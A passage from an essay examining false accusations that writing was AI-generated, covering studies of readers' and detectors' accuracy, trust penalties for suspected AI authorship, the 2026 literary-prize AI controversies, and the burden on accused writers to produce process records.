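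"Delve", probably the most famous giveaway, is the same kind of cue as "testament". The em dash is a weaker cue, since novelists and newspapers used it long before chatbots existed. Even a cue that is more common in machine writing can mislead readers where most posts are human, just as a detector's flags can. Suppose, to use invented but plausible figures, that machines write 10% of the posts on a forum, and that 60% of the machine-written posts and 20% of the human ones contain an em dash. A reader who accuses everyone who uses the mark will be wrong three times in four.

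Several cues together are much stronger evidence than one, and the frequent users worked roughly this way. But they had learned their cues from the models of the time, and that knowledge goes out of date. The annotator who relied on vocabulary did worse when the text came from an unfamiliar model. Someone who still looks for "delve" in 2026 may be checking for a chatbot that few people use any more, and will still wrongly suspect people who have always liked the word.

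### Training, expertise and groups

A short lesson doesn't seem to make readers better at recognizing machine text. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) showed 252 people in the UK replies to health questions about either diabetes or back pain. Medical professionals had written some of the replies on Reddit, and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had written the others. Half of the participants had the condition or lived with someone who did. Half received feedback on three practice replies, with notes pointing out the signs of machine text. Neither the training nor the lived experience made a detectable difference.

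Readers' accuracy in telling human replies from machine ones varied by topic. People judging back-pain replies got 2.02 out of three right on average, while those judging diabetes replies got 1.42, about what guessing would achieve. Many readers found the machine's diabetes advice warm and personal and concluded that a human had written it. Each topic had only three questions, though, so the gap may come from those particular replies.

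This result suggests that other nurses may be no better than anyone else at telling whether a chatbot worded the nurse's post on staffing. They should be far better at the more important task of judging whether two nurses for thirty patients is realistic for a night shift.

Groups can do better than individuals at detecting AI-generated media, but they can also lean toward calling real media AI. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members judge whether images and videos are real. Some people post items whose origin they already know, to test the others. The group's combined verdict was right on 72.3% of 285 such items. It missed 24 of the 119 AI items and called 55 of the 166 real ones AI.

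Over about a year, the odds that the forum, whose members look for fakes, would call a real item AI rose by roughly 16% a month. Its ability to catch AI items seems to have improved at a similar pace, so overall accuracy did not clearly change. Elmas cannot say why these changes happened, but generators may have become more realistic, the forum's habits may have shifted, or members may have posted harder items.

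The members' reasons help explain the bias. Of the 10,745 comments that argued for a verdict, 70.5% pointed to something in the picture, such as an odd hand or a strange shadow. Only 3.9% traced the item to its source, for instance by searching for earlier copies of the image, though a forum rule against posting the answer probably keeps that number down. Commenters who cited their own knowledge of the subject, such as horse owners judging how a horse moves, concluded "AI" only 35% of the time, compared with 53% for commenters overall. People who know what unusual but real things look like seem to be a useful check on everyone else.

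Small groups of commenters often misjudged whether items were AI-generated. On the 20 items where exactly three people gave a reasoned verdict, the majority was right nine times, and in nine of its eleven mistakes it called a real item AI. With four or more such verdicts, the majority was right on 85% of items, but only 27 items qualified. Commenters could also read each other's comments, so their verdicts were not independent.

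Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, found more generous readers. They asked 214 LinkedIn users whether AI had altered posts they had just read. The users mostly assumed that a human had written a post unless something changed their minds. They correctly identified 67% of the human posts and 43% of the AI-altered ones.

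Put side by side, the studies give a rough idea of how often people call human work machine-made when someone asks them to judge:

| Study | Human work | Who judged | Share called AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues, 2022 | Online self-descriptions | Paid online participants | 48% |
| Russell and colleagues | Published articles | Four people who don't write with chatbots | about 52% |
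| Russell and colleagues | Published articles | Five frequent chatbot users, each alone | 1% to 12% |
| Russell and colleagues | Published articles | The same five, by majority vote | 0% |
| Elmas | Real images and videos | A Reddit forum, collectively | 33% |
| Joos and colleagues | LinkedIn posts from before 2020 | LinkedIn users | 22% |

The LinkedIn figure is lower partly because readers could answer "don't know", which they did for 13% of posts. Readers' expectations probably also contributed, since the Reddit members had come to look for fakes, while the LinkedIn users had just read some posts. Members of an ordinary forum that has recently fallen for a hoax may start to behave more like the Reddit group.

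People rarely know how well they can recognise AI writing. In *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 217 people about question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange and found them confident that they could recognise AI content. They also note that when such sites introduced rules against AI content, some users complained that their answers had been wrongly deleted.

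### The Replicant Effect

The classic measurement of how much trust a suspected writer loses comes from 2019, before most people had used a chatbot. In *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues asked people to imagine choosing a host on a site like Airbnb. Participants read ten short host profiles and rated, from 0 to 100, whether each host would keep a clean home, care about their needs and deal with them honestly. The team averaged the three ratings into a trust score. Real hosts had written every profile, and the researchers varied only what they told readers.

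In one study, some readers were told that the hosts had written the profiles, and others that an AI system had written all of them. Across 389 people, the hosts' average trust score was 66.64 in both groups.

Suspected AI authorship did lower trust in hosts when readers believed they were looking at a mixture of human-written and AI-written profiles. Just under 200 new participants rated the same profiles after hearing that AI had written some of them, and placed each profile on a six-point scale from "definitely human-written" to "definitely AI-generated". For hosts with trustworthy-looking profiles, each step towards AI was associated with a drop of about 2.5 points in trust. For hosts whose profiles already looked untrustworthy, the drop was only about 0.8 points a step.

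This pattern could run either way, since a reader who dislikes a host may be quicker to call the profile artificial. So the team ran a randomised experiment with 208 people and 30 new profiles, all of average trustworthiness. Earlier readers had picked out half of them as sounding most like AI and half as sounding most human. A control group heard nothing about AI and trusted the AI-sounding profiles slightly more than the others, at 71.1 against 69.3. The remaining participants heard that a machine had written some of the profiles, and the AI-sounding ones lost ground:

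| What readers saw | Change in trust for AI-sounding profiles, relative to the human-sounding ones |
|---|---|
| No labels | −3.1 points |
| A label on each AI-sounding profile saying that it was generated | −4.4 points |
| No labels, but readers first rated how likely each profile was to be AI | −5.0 points |

The unlabelled result is the weakest, because it was statistically significant only in an analysis that accounted for some people being more trusting than others. Jakesch and colleagues named the pattern the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. When people believe they are reading a mix of human and machine texts, they distrust the ones they think a machine wrote. If every text has the same source, readers have no reason to use the source to tell writers apart. In a mix, a profile that sounds AI-written stands out, and some participants read it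 as a sign of the host's character. One called such profiles "a bit lazy" and wondered what else the host would be lazy about.

People wrote all the profiles in the 2019 experiments, so every loss of trust fell on someone whose own writing readers had taken for a machine's. That makes the work unusually relevant to false accusations. The label result shows the effect of someone in authority falsely telling readers that a text is generated, and the unlabelled result shows the effect of readers' own suspicions when they know only that machine text is around. Trust in human writing fell by similar amounts in both cases.

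A difference of three to five points out of 100 is modest, at most about a third of the typical spread between ratings, but individual readers can be much harsher. Participants who called a profile "definitely AI-generated" gave the host 61.7 on average, while those who called it "definitely human-written" gave 78.3. This is a correlation, so some of the gap of nearly 17 points may reflect dislike that came before the suspicion. More worrying than the size of the gap is that participants who leaned only slightly towards AI trusted the host as little as those who were sure. An accuser would therefore only need to raise a slight suspicion, without convincing anyone.

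These were profiles on a booking site, though, and the site supposedly offered the "AI system" as a convenience. Nobody suggested that the hosts did not exist. People who dismiss the nurse's post often mean that there is no nurse, and that suspicion could reduce trust much more.

### Admitting it, and being found out

More recent experiments test how much people trust those who admit to using AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 of them for *The transparency dilemma*, with over 5,000 participants according to the trade publication Verdict. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports three of the results. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

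Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to legitimacy: readers feel that using AI for the task is not quite proper. Rewording the disclosure did not prevent the loss, and neither did making disclosure compulsory or telling people about the AI use beforehand. The loss was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Writing for the University of Arizona, they leave open whether it will fade as AI becomes ordinary.

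For accused writers, the most important result is Schilke and Reimann's finding that people lost more trust when someone else exposed their AI use than when they admitted it themselves. A reader who believes a false accusation thinks she is watching such an exposure, so the writer's denial looks like what a guilty person would say. If the nurse who had a chatbot tidy her grammar mentions it, some readers will trust her less, and if she doesn't and somebody guesses, they may trust her even less.

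In these experiments the AI use was supposed to be real, so they do not measure what happens to people who are falsely accused of it. They also measure how people judge a professional or a firm, not whether people believe a report.

Labels on content have had weaker effects. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment with news articles, found that a label describing the AI use in detail lowered trust, but a one-line label did not. Readers checked the article's sources more with either kind of label, and most with the detailed one. Joos and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Li and Yang, who put AI labels on both human-written content and AI-generated misinformation and found no significant change in how accurate or credible people thought the content was.

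An AI label may lower readers' opinion of a writer more reliably than their belief in a claim, which would reconcile these findings. That is a guess, since the experiments differ in many other ways. If it is right, anonymous witnesses are at a disadvantage, because readers have little to go on besides their opinion of the witness. A hospital's press release about staffing could lose less credibility from the same label.

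The extra source-checking is also good evidence for defenders of suspicion, because it shows that a label can make readers more careful. But the nurse's anonymous post has no sources to check, and its readers are more likely to scroll past.

### What readers give to machine text they don't notice

When nobody mentions AI, using it doesn't hurt a writer and often helps. Joos and colleagues took six LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Gemma 3, revise them under four different instructions. Each reader rated one original and three revised posts for trustworthiness and only later had to guess which was which. The revised posts scored an average of 0.016 points higher on a five-point scale, with a margin of error from −0.09 to +0.13. Any average effect of AI editing on trust in such posts is therefore very small.

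One instruction told the model to add an idea that the author had never had. Readers trusted those posts more than posts the model had only refined, by 0.23 points, and were also more likely to identify them as AI (49% against 39%). When the model was told not to sound like AI, readers still flagged its posts 45% of the time.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) measured trust with real money. British volunteers wrote paragraphs on political questions, and chatbots produced versions that the writers could edit. Then 802 readers, who did not know about the AI, each received 20 pence per round and decided how much to pass to a paragraph's writer. The researchers tripled that amount, and the writer could return some of it or keep it all. Readers passed 1.56 pence more to writers who had AI help than to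 writers who did not.

The bonus was 0.58 pence where the chatbot had changed the impression the writer made only a little, and 2.49 pence where it had changed it a lot. Across the wider study, with more than 11,000 readers, AI help made writers seem more confident, better informed and better educated. It also made the odds that readers would take them for native English speakers about four times higher. This gives a nurse who writes in her second language a strong reason to use a chatbot, but a suspicious reader may hold the same prose that earns her this extra trust against her.

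Together, these two studies are the strongest experimental case for suspicion. Without it, readers reward polish that the writer did not supply, and they can like a post more because of an idea that a machine made up. Giving suspected writing less credit would be a sensible correction if readers suspected the right texts, but most people's guesses about authorship are close to chance, so human writers who sound like AI are unfairly doubted. Readers as skilled as the frequent AI users in Russell and colleagues' study could make this correction quite fairly, at least for long articles, though they too would be judging only the wording.

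The LinkedIn readers who said afterwards that they had judged posts by whether they "sounded like AI" rated the revised posts slightly lower than the originals. The correlation was weak (−0.18, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship), and the study did not assign readers to be suspicious, so it does not show that suspicion caused the lower ratings.

### What people mean when they say "AI-generated"

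Outside the laboratory, people who accuse a text of being AI-written are often also complaining about its quality. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, collected 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and had a language model score how strongly each reviewer suspected AI authorship. Overall, 4.4% of the reviews expressed clear suspicion, but the share was 35.1% (13 of 37) for books about generative AI. The next highest category was gardening, at 5.7%.

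Reviewers who suspected AI complained much more about shallow content and poor presentation than other critical reviewers did. Some used "AI-generated" as little more than an insult for formulaic writing. For some books, several reviewers independently gave concrete reasons, such as leftover ChatGPT replies in the text or an author who did not seem to exist. Dibia could not establish which books were machine-written, so the share of false accusations is unknown.

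These two kinds of review should carry different weight. A nonexistent author is evidence about whether a person wrote the book, and that evidence is stronger when several reviewers discover it independently. "Reads like ChatGPT" may mean only that the reviewer was bored. On a page of search results, though, both look like the same accusation. A high average rating can also hide them. The most-flagged book kept an average of 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI.

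### Does doubt spread to writing no machine touched?

The losses described so far affect texts that readers singled out. A broader worry is spillover. Once people know that some comments on a site may come from a machine, they may doubt all of them, including those written without AI.

In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drafts or improves supportive replies to strangers on mental health forums, and interviewed 15 people who tried it. Several liked the tool but feared what would happen if everyone had it. One said that people in distress would start to wonder, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?" Kim and colleagues call this "authorship spillover". Their participants predicted it, but the study did not measure it.

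The prediction is plausible, since people value a supportive comment partly for showing that someone took the trouble to write it. If readers can no longer assume that, they value the same comment less, even when a person wrote all of it. Testimony depends on a similar assumption, that someone experienced what it describes.

The closest thing to a measurement is a randomised experiment on Airbnb profiles, in which doubt spread only to human writing that matched readers' idea of machine writing. Telling readers that a machine had written some of the profiles did not significantly lower trust in the human-sounding ones, and the estimates ran slightly upwards. Trust fell in the AI-sounding profiles, though people had written those too. If doubt spreads this way, writers with a formal or regular style would lose the most trust.

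An experiment lasting a few minutes cannot show how a community changes over a year. The best evidence on that comes from the forum Elmas studied, whose members became more inclined to call real images AI. But they had joined to look for fakes, and the study covered images, not writing. The LinkedIn readers, tested in 2026 after years of chatbots, still assumed a human author when unsure, which suggests that readers there had not yet become generally suspicious.

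The 2019 results also hint that the loss of trust might shrink again. Readers trusted hosts no less when they thought that AI had written every profile, so if everyone online used AI to polish their posts, readers might stop distrusting people for it. But this depends on each profile having a real host. If readers came to believe that machines had invented most of a forum's posts, they would be right to trust it less.

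None of the experiments described here tests the nurse's situation, in which a stranger falsely claims that a chatbot wrote a true first-hand account. They change labels, admissions or readers' expectations instead. Researchers could show the same account of a night shift to randomly chosen groups, with and without the reply "ChatGPT wrote this", and ask readers how likely they think it is that two nurses really looked after thirty patients and whether they would pass the report on. Another group could see the accusation followed by the nurse's answer and her process record, such as an early draft with its timestamp. Comparing the groups would show how much of the lost belief her answer and record could restore.

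## Prizewinning writers accused of using AI

Nobody has run that experiment on the nurse's post, but in 2026 several fiction writers went through something close to it. They were publicly accused of using AI to write their work, and most answered with a process record, meaning the drafts, timestamps and correspondence that show how a work was made. Fiction writers, unlike people giving testimony, don't ask readers to believe that the events took place. Their cases are still useful here because institutions investigated some of them in far more detail than any forum would, and because the accusations fell largely on writers from outside Britain and the United States.

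### The Caine Prize

In early October 2026, Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a 37-year-old Zimbabwean, won the Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". In the story, a father leaves his civil service job and spends money his family doesn't have on exotic fish, in a country suffering hyperinflation. Days later, *The Atlantic* published an article by the journalist Vauhini Vara titled "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI". According to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), Vara wrote that the narrator had "all the personality of a chatbot" and that Pangram flagged almost the entire story.

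The one exception was an excerpt from another author's poem, according to the Associated Press report *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026). This counts slightly in the detector's favour, since a tool that flagged everything would have flagged the poem too.

Kundizeza denied using AI. He said that the characters and setting came partly from his own life and that the story reflected what his family went through during Zimbabwe's years of economic turmoil. The accusation therefore gave readers who believed it reason to doubt his testimony about his family as well. He also answered the suggestion that the story was too unlike his earlier work, saying that a writer can change style or improve a good deal in five or more years. This is a fair objection, because treating a leap in quality as evidence of AI use casts the most suspicion on writers who have improved.

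The prize opened a review on 11 October. Its staff interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and *The Shallow Tales Review*, which had first published the story. An independent digital forensics investigator analysed the metadata of his drafts. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, there were four Word documents before the final submission, representing "up to 27 hours" of writing and editing. Work began in April 2025 and ended that June, after a long exchange with the poet whose work had inspired the story. The reviewers found no evidence that generative AI had produced it. On 11 November the trustees confirmed the award and called the matter closed, and the prize announced new rules on AI for 2027.

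This is good evidence, with some gaps. NPR reported the 27 hours as a total, but the prize wrote "up to" 27 hours. If the figure comes from Word's own editing counter, it includes time when the document was open and nobody was typing. Someone could also paste or retype generated text over several weeks and produce four plausible files. The correspondence is harder to fake because the poet has a copy, and the publisher's documents are also harder to fake. But the prize's statement is a few lines long and doesn't name the investigator or reproduce the analysis, so outsiders have to trust an organisation that would have been embarrassed by the opposite result.

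### What 25 human scores can prove

*The Atlantic* responded to its critics by telling NPR that Pangram rated this story almost 100% AI and all 25 previous Caine winners 100% human, and that it was in the public interest to raise the possibility that Pangram was right. The earlier winners are a sensible control, because if Pangram tended to flag African literary fiction, it should have flagged some of them.

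How much it proves depends on the size of the sample. Let f be Pangram's true false positive rate on stories like these. The chance that 25 human stories all pass is

(1 − f)^25

If f is 1%, the chance of 25 clean scores is 78%. The chance is 28% if f is 5%, and less than half a percent if f is 20%, so a rate of 20% is very hard to believe. It drops to one in twenty, the usual cut-off, when f is about 11%. A tool that wrongly flags one African prize story in nine could therefore still have produced *The Atlantic*'s result.

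A rate that high is possible, but the wider tests of Pangram point to a much lower one. The 25 stories are useful because they are the right kind of writing. However, many have been online for years, so Pangram may have been trained on some of them. Most also date from before ChatGPT. People who now read chatbot prose every day may have picked up some of its habits, which would make a human story from 2025 harder to classify than one from 2010. Nobody has measured either effect.

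When a prizewinning writer is accused of using AI, a detector's flag and a convincing record of the writing process are evidence for opposite conclusions. Invented but plausible numbers show how they combine. Suppose machines wrote 100 of 1,000 prizewinning stories, and a detector catches 90% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. It flags 90 machine-written stories and 9 human ones, so a flagged story is ten times as likely to be machine-written as human. Now suppose 80% of honest writers can produce a convincing process record, and 10% of those who used a chatbot can fake one. Among the flagged stories with convincing records, about 9 are machine-written and 7 are human, so the odds are nearly even. If only 1% of the chatbot users can fake a record, human stories outnumber machine-written ones in that group by eight to one.

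A prize's clearance and a detector's score are both evidence, but not proof. People who trust the score and people who trust the drafts may simply disagree about how easy drafts are to fake. Some readers still doubt the Caine Prize's verdict, and they aren't necessarily prejudiced or careless.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The same argument had already arisen over the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, which is free to enter, takes unpublished fiction and picks one winner from each of five regions. On 12 May the literary magazine *Granta* published the 2026 regional winners, and readers soon accused the Caribbean winner, Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, of generating "The Serpent in the Grove" with AI. Literary Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was (very likely) written by AI* called the evidence strong. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that Pangram also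 found at least some AI use in the stories of two other regional winners.

Some of the accusers' reasons were better than others. Ian Leslie, writing in the newsletter *The Ruffian*, complained that the prose strained to sound deep but had nothing to say, though he conceded that plenty of human literary fiction does the same. He added that Nazir's only current online presence was a LinkedIn profile on which every post was clearly AI-written. That shows at most that Nazir uses chatbots for LinkedIn. UnHerd, a British online magazine, was suspicious of another winner because she began sentences in lower case on her profile but used flawless grammar and many semicolons in her story. Most people take more care over a competition entry than over a profile, so this is almost no evidence that she used AI.

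Leslie also reports the accusers' strongest evidence. Pangram's developer ran the tool on every winning story since 2012, and it rated all of them human except one from 2025 and three from 2026. With five winners a year, that is none of about 65 through 2024, then four of the next ten. Chance is very unlikely to explain the jump. If all ten recent stories were human, four or more would be flagged only about 2% of the time at an 11% false positive rate, and about two times in a million at a 1% rate. Either AI had some part in several of these stories, or something else changed, such as how people write or which stories the judges like. The "some AI" verdicts are weaker evidence than the others, as "mixed" results usually are.

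The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, first replied on 19 May in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026). It said that feeding unpublished work to an AI checker would raise problems of consent and ownership, that all the shortlisted writers had personally stated that they used no AI, and that the prize "must operate on the principle of trust" until a reliable method of detecting AI existed. Three days later it promised a full review and said it was concerned about the tone of the debate, since many finalists were early in their careers and had never had such attention.

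The Commonwealth Foundation's *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (2026) announced on 22 June that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". Staff had talked to all the regional winners about how they worked and had examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. All five winners kept their awards. On 30 June Nazir won the overall prize, as reported in Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026).

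The Foundation again declined to use detectors, citing consent and unpublished work. That is a good reason not to scan 7,800 entries, but a weak one for the five stories that *Granta* had already published and the accusers had already scanned. The Foundation could have asked the five authors, who were cooperating, for consent. It also pointed out that at least seven people had read each winner, but that offers little protection unless some of them know chatbot prose well. The phrase "not used to write" also leaves open whether anyone used a chatbot to edit.

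*Granta* ended its partnership with the prize, which went back to 2012. Brittle Paper (2026), a site about African literature, took this as a sign that clearance by a prize doesn't restore the industry's confidence. That is slightly too strong, because *Granta* had decided before the verdict was public. The statement clearing the writers already includes an answer to a question about the magazine's change of policy. The verdict doesn't seem to have changed the decision, though, and in October Kejera was still describing the May publication as the last.

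### When drafts were not enough

Other writers accused in 2026 did much worse, and the strength of their records doesn't fully explain why.

| Writer | Work | Process record | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza | Short story | Four drafts, metadata, correspondence | Kept the Caine Prize |
| Jamir Nazir | Short story | Drafts, time-stamped documents, notes | Cleared, then won the overall Commonwealth prize |
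| Jerry Falade | Debut novel | Time-stamped drafts, notes, WhatsApp messages | Agents withdrew the book |
| Kathryn O'Connor Mertens | Debut novel | Eleven drafts, notebook of plans | Agent dropped her |
| Thélyson Orélien | Debut novel | Began compiling evidence, then stopped | Removed from the Goncourt longlist, dropped by publisher |

Falade, a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry in Dallas, had sold his crime novel *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body* and a second book to Minotaur, part of Macmillan, after fourteen bidders competed for them. SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026) puts the deal at $2.4 million. On 29 July 2026 his agents withdrew the manuscript. They told publishers they were "no longer able to authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved", according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026). Falade said that the story,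 characters and voice were his and that he had the drafts, notes and messages to show it.

Falade's agents said that they had asked him about AI before selling the book and could no longer substantiate his answers, and that his account had changed in some respects. They didn't say that a machine had written it. A changed story is a fair reason for doubt, though people also misremember how they wrote something. SmarterArticles also points to a commercial reason. American copyright law doesn't protect machine-generated material without enough human authorship, so a publisher paying millions for the rights needs to know that they exist, and doubt alone is enough to end a deal. The agents' test, whether they could prove that Falade hadn't used AI, was harder for a writer to pass than that of the Caine trustees, who asked whether there was evidence that Kundizeza had.

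The treatment of Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, who grew up in Canada and lives in England, is harder to defend. In November her agent, Sara O'Keefe, wrote to colleagues that she was dropping Mertens over concerns about AI in the novel *Wild Horse Country*. In the letter, which Kathleen Schmidt reproduced on Substack, O'Keefe acknowledged that Mertens had shown her eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plotting plans, but wrote that there was still a "significant question-mark" over the book. Schmidt says that Pangram flagged it and two other detectors did not. Mertens denies using AI and offers the drafts, handwritten notes and research as proof, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*. Kundizeza kept his prize with four drafts, but Mertens had no independent investigator to read her eleven.

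The decision against the author in the Goncourt case rested on more than a detector score. Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian, was one of sixteen novelists on the first list for the Prix Goncourt, France's leading literary award. An anonymous X account named "Balance ton Claude", roughly "Denounce your Claude", accused him of having AI write almost all of *C'était ça ou mourir*. A Pangram analysis followed, and its designer said he had no doubt that there was AI in the text, though he admitted that a statistical result carries some uncertainty. Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026) reports that the Goncourt academy called the book "in all likelihood very largely the product of an artificial intelligence".

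The academy removed the novel on 25 September, according to *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy* (Murua, 2026). Its president, Philippe Claudel, said that every detector had pointed the same way and also cited revelations of plagiarism (*Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs*, RTL, 2026). The detectors' agreement is weaker evidence if they learned from similar data and so make the same mistakes.

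Orélien denied that a machine had generated any sentence of the book. By mid-October he had stopped gathering evidence of his authorship, and sales had slowed, according to *Quebec author drops effort to prove novel was not written with AI* (2026), a news item from Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing software. His Canadian publisher, Boréal, then commissioned an outside analysis, which found traces of AI markers in the metadata of some working files. Boréal cut ties with him, but said that it couldn't establish how he had used AI and that there might never be a definitive answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over alleged AI use* (2026). Such markers could come from a chatbot that wrote a chapter or from one that checked the spelling. Still, this is the only one of the five cases in which someone reported a trace of AI in the author's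 own files, and it shows that inspecting drafts can hurt a writer as well as help.

An academic case from before this wave shows what a strong record looks like. In 2024 the ecologist Elizabeth Wolkovich described in *Nature* how a reviewer had called her manuscript "obviously ChatGPT" and the journal's editor had half agreed. Wolkovich writes in plain text files under version control, a system programmers use to save each round of changes with a date and a description, so she could show how the paper had developed. Unlike four finished Word drafts, a version history also shows the changes between drafts, including abandoned sentences, and it would take much more work to fake. Few novelists use such a system, and most people posting on a forum have never heard of it.

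### Are the accused singled out by race?

NPR reported that all the authors accused in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite. Radical Books Collective, a group that runs book clubs and literary events, named Nazir, Falade, Orélien and Kundizeza as Black authors targeted in "digital lynchings". Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR "it is racism". Courquet-Lesaulnier (2026), in *People Love AI. Unless They Think a Black Writer Used It*, argues that there is a double standard because publishers can use AI for marketing copy and rejection letters, while a writer who sounds like a chatbot has to defend their work.

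NPR's sentence is about awards, but writers have also been accused outside the prize scandals. The wider list includes Mertens, the two other Commonwealth winners and the prize's flagged winner from 2025. It also includes Mia Ballard, whose horror novel *Shy Girl* Hachette cancelled this spring after readers had complained for months about the prose and the *New York Times* had brought the publisher evidence of AI use, according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). Another is the Peruvian novelist David Silva Rojas. *The Part About the Machines* (Tipismana Urbano, 2026) recounts how the newspaper *El País* relied on Pangram to declare his award-winning *Donde el agua trabaja* 99% AI. News reports tend to give these writers' countries but not their race, so "all" is hard to check beyond the best-known names. By nationality, at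 least, the wider list is more mixed than the prize scandals suggest.

Even where the statement holds, the race of an accused Caine Prize winner is almost no evidence of the accuser's motives, because only African writing is eligible. The Commonwealth prize similarly reserves most of its regional awards for Africa, Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific. It matters more why people checked these prizes and not others. A fair test would run the same detector on every winning work from a broad set of awards in the same years, including awards that mostly go to white authors, and publish all the scores.

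Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* lists prizewinning works in which AI use was open, confirmed or suspected. AI was permitted or openly used in winning works from Japan, Slovakia, Russia, Britain and the United States. The American memoirist Luke Stoffel told an award's organisers that he had used ChatGPT for grammar and structure, and still won a silver medal. AI use at prizes is therefore not confined to writers from poorer countries. But the list can't show whether there is bias, because most of these authors volunteered the information and the accused did not.

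The claim that the detector is biased is the weakest part of the charge. Kejera calls detectors unreliable and biased against "non-standard" English, which was a fair description of the tools of 2023 but is a poor one of Pangram. *The Atlantic*'s 25 human scores also weaken the claim, because they all belong to winners of an African prize.

There is better reason to worry about human readers. Friday Things' *The Problem With the Latest AI Literary Scandal Isn't Actually the AI* argues that critics of "The Serpent in the Grove" lumped real signs of machine prose together with phrases and ideas that were merely unfamiliar to them. A reader who has never heard Trinidadian English can easily mistake a local idiom for AI writing. Readers also choose whose stories to run through a detector, and an accurate detector does not correct for that choice. If people scan Black writers' work more often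 than others', Black writers will make up a disproportionate share of those caught and those wrongly flagged, even if the software treats everyone alike.

### "ChatGPT writes like me"

African writers have offered an explanation of why their prose attracts suspicion. In December 2025 the Kenyan writer Marcus Olang' published an essay titled *I'm Kenyan. I Don't Write Like ChatGPT. ChatGPT Writes Like Me*. He describes the English compositions that Kenyan children practised for their national primary school exam. Teachers rewarded a proverb or a striking line at the start, a rich vocabulary and balanced, well-linked sentences. That style came from colonial schooling, and it now sounds robotic to someone who grew up with looser American prose.

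Nigerians had made a similar point in April 2024, after the American investor Paul Graham remarked on X that an email pitching him a project contained the word "delve". Many replied that the word was ordinary in the formal English they had learned at school.

School English can explain why someone first suspected a story. Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers took any "fancy" word for a sign of AI, and a style taught for marks is full of such words. But it can't easily explain why Pangram rated one Caine winner AI and 25 others human, since many of the 25 went through schools in the same tradition.

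### What it costs to clear one's name

It took a month to clear Kundizeza of an accusation made with one scan and an article, and during that time he worried that the article would end his career. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that he was "relieved" when the prize cleared him and said that the whole business had been unnecessary. Even weeks later, he told NPR that some people were still holding on to the Pangram score, and that anyone who argues with such a score looks "anti-tech".

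The harm also spreads to people nobody set out to accuse. Kejera notes that the check on the Commonwealth winners put every story since 2012 through Pangram without the authors' express permission. According to Global Voices' *The Serpent in the Code* (2026), Sharma Taylor, a Jamaican author on the jury, came under suspicion for the blurb accompanying Nazir's story, a blurb Pangram rated "AI-assisted".

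An honest writer who drafts by hand and throws the pages away, or who overwrites the same file every evening, may have no records to show. Those who did keep records must let strangers see them, including unfinished work and, in Falade's case, private messages to friends.

These terms would be much worse for the nurse. The only record of how she wrote her account might be a hasty draft on her phone and the chat in which she asked for better grammar, and anyone who had asked only about the wording would take that chat as proof of the accusation. The file could contain her name, and messages to the colleague who shared her shift would identify him too. Kundizeza could answer his accusers because he had signed his story and a prize committee was willing to spend a month on it, but an anonymous witness has neither advantage.

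## Reporters, freelancers and the editors who screen them

Anonymous witnesses often take their story to a reporter, who can check it and publish it under a byline. But many reporters are freelancers, whom an editor may not know either. A freelancer usually starts by emailing a short pitch for a story, from which the editor has to judge whether the writer exists, can reach the people she mentions and will do the reporting. Since 2025 editors have had good reason to doubt all three.

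### The freelancer who invented a town

In August 2025 Jacob Furedi, the editor of Dispatch, a new publication for long reported stories, received a pitch from someone calling herself Margaux Blanchard. She offered a story about Gravemont, a nonexistent former mining town in rural Colorado where she said scientists and former police officers taught death investigation with real human remains. Furedi thought the pitch sounded like ChatGPT, though otherwise it was perfect for him. He could find nothing about Gravemont online. Blanchard said that the town didn't advertise itself and that she had pieced the story together from public records requests and talks with former trainees. When he asked to see the requests, she ignored the question.

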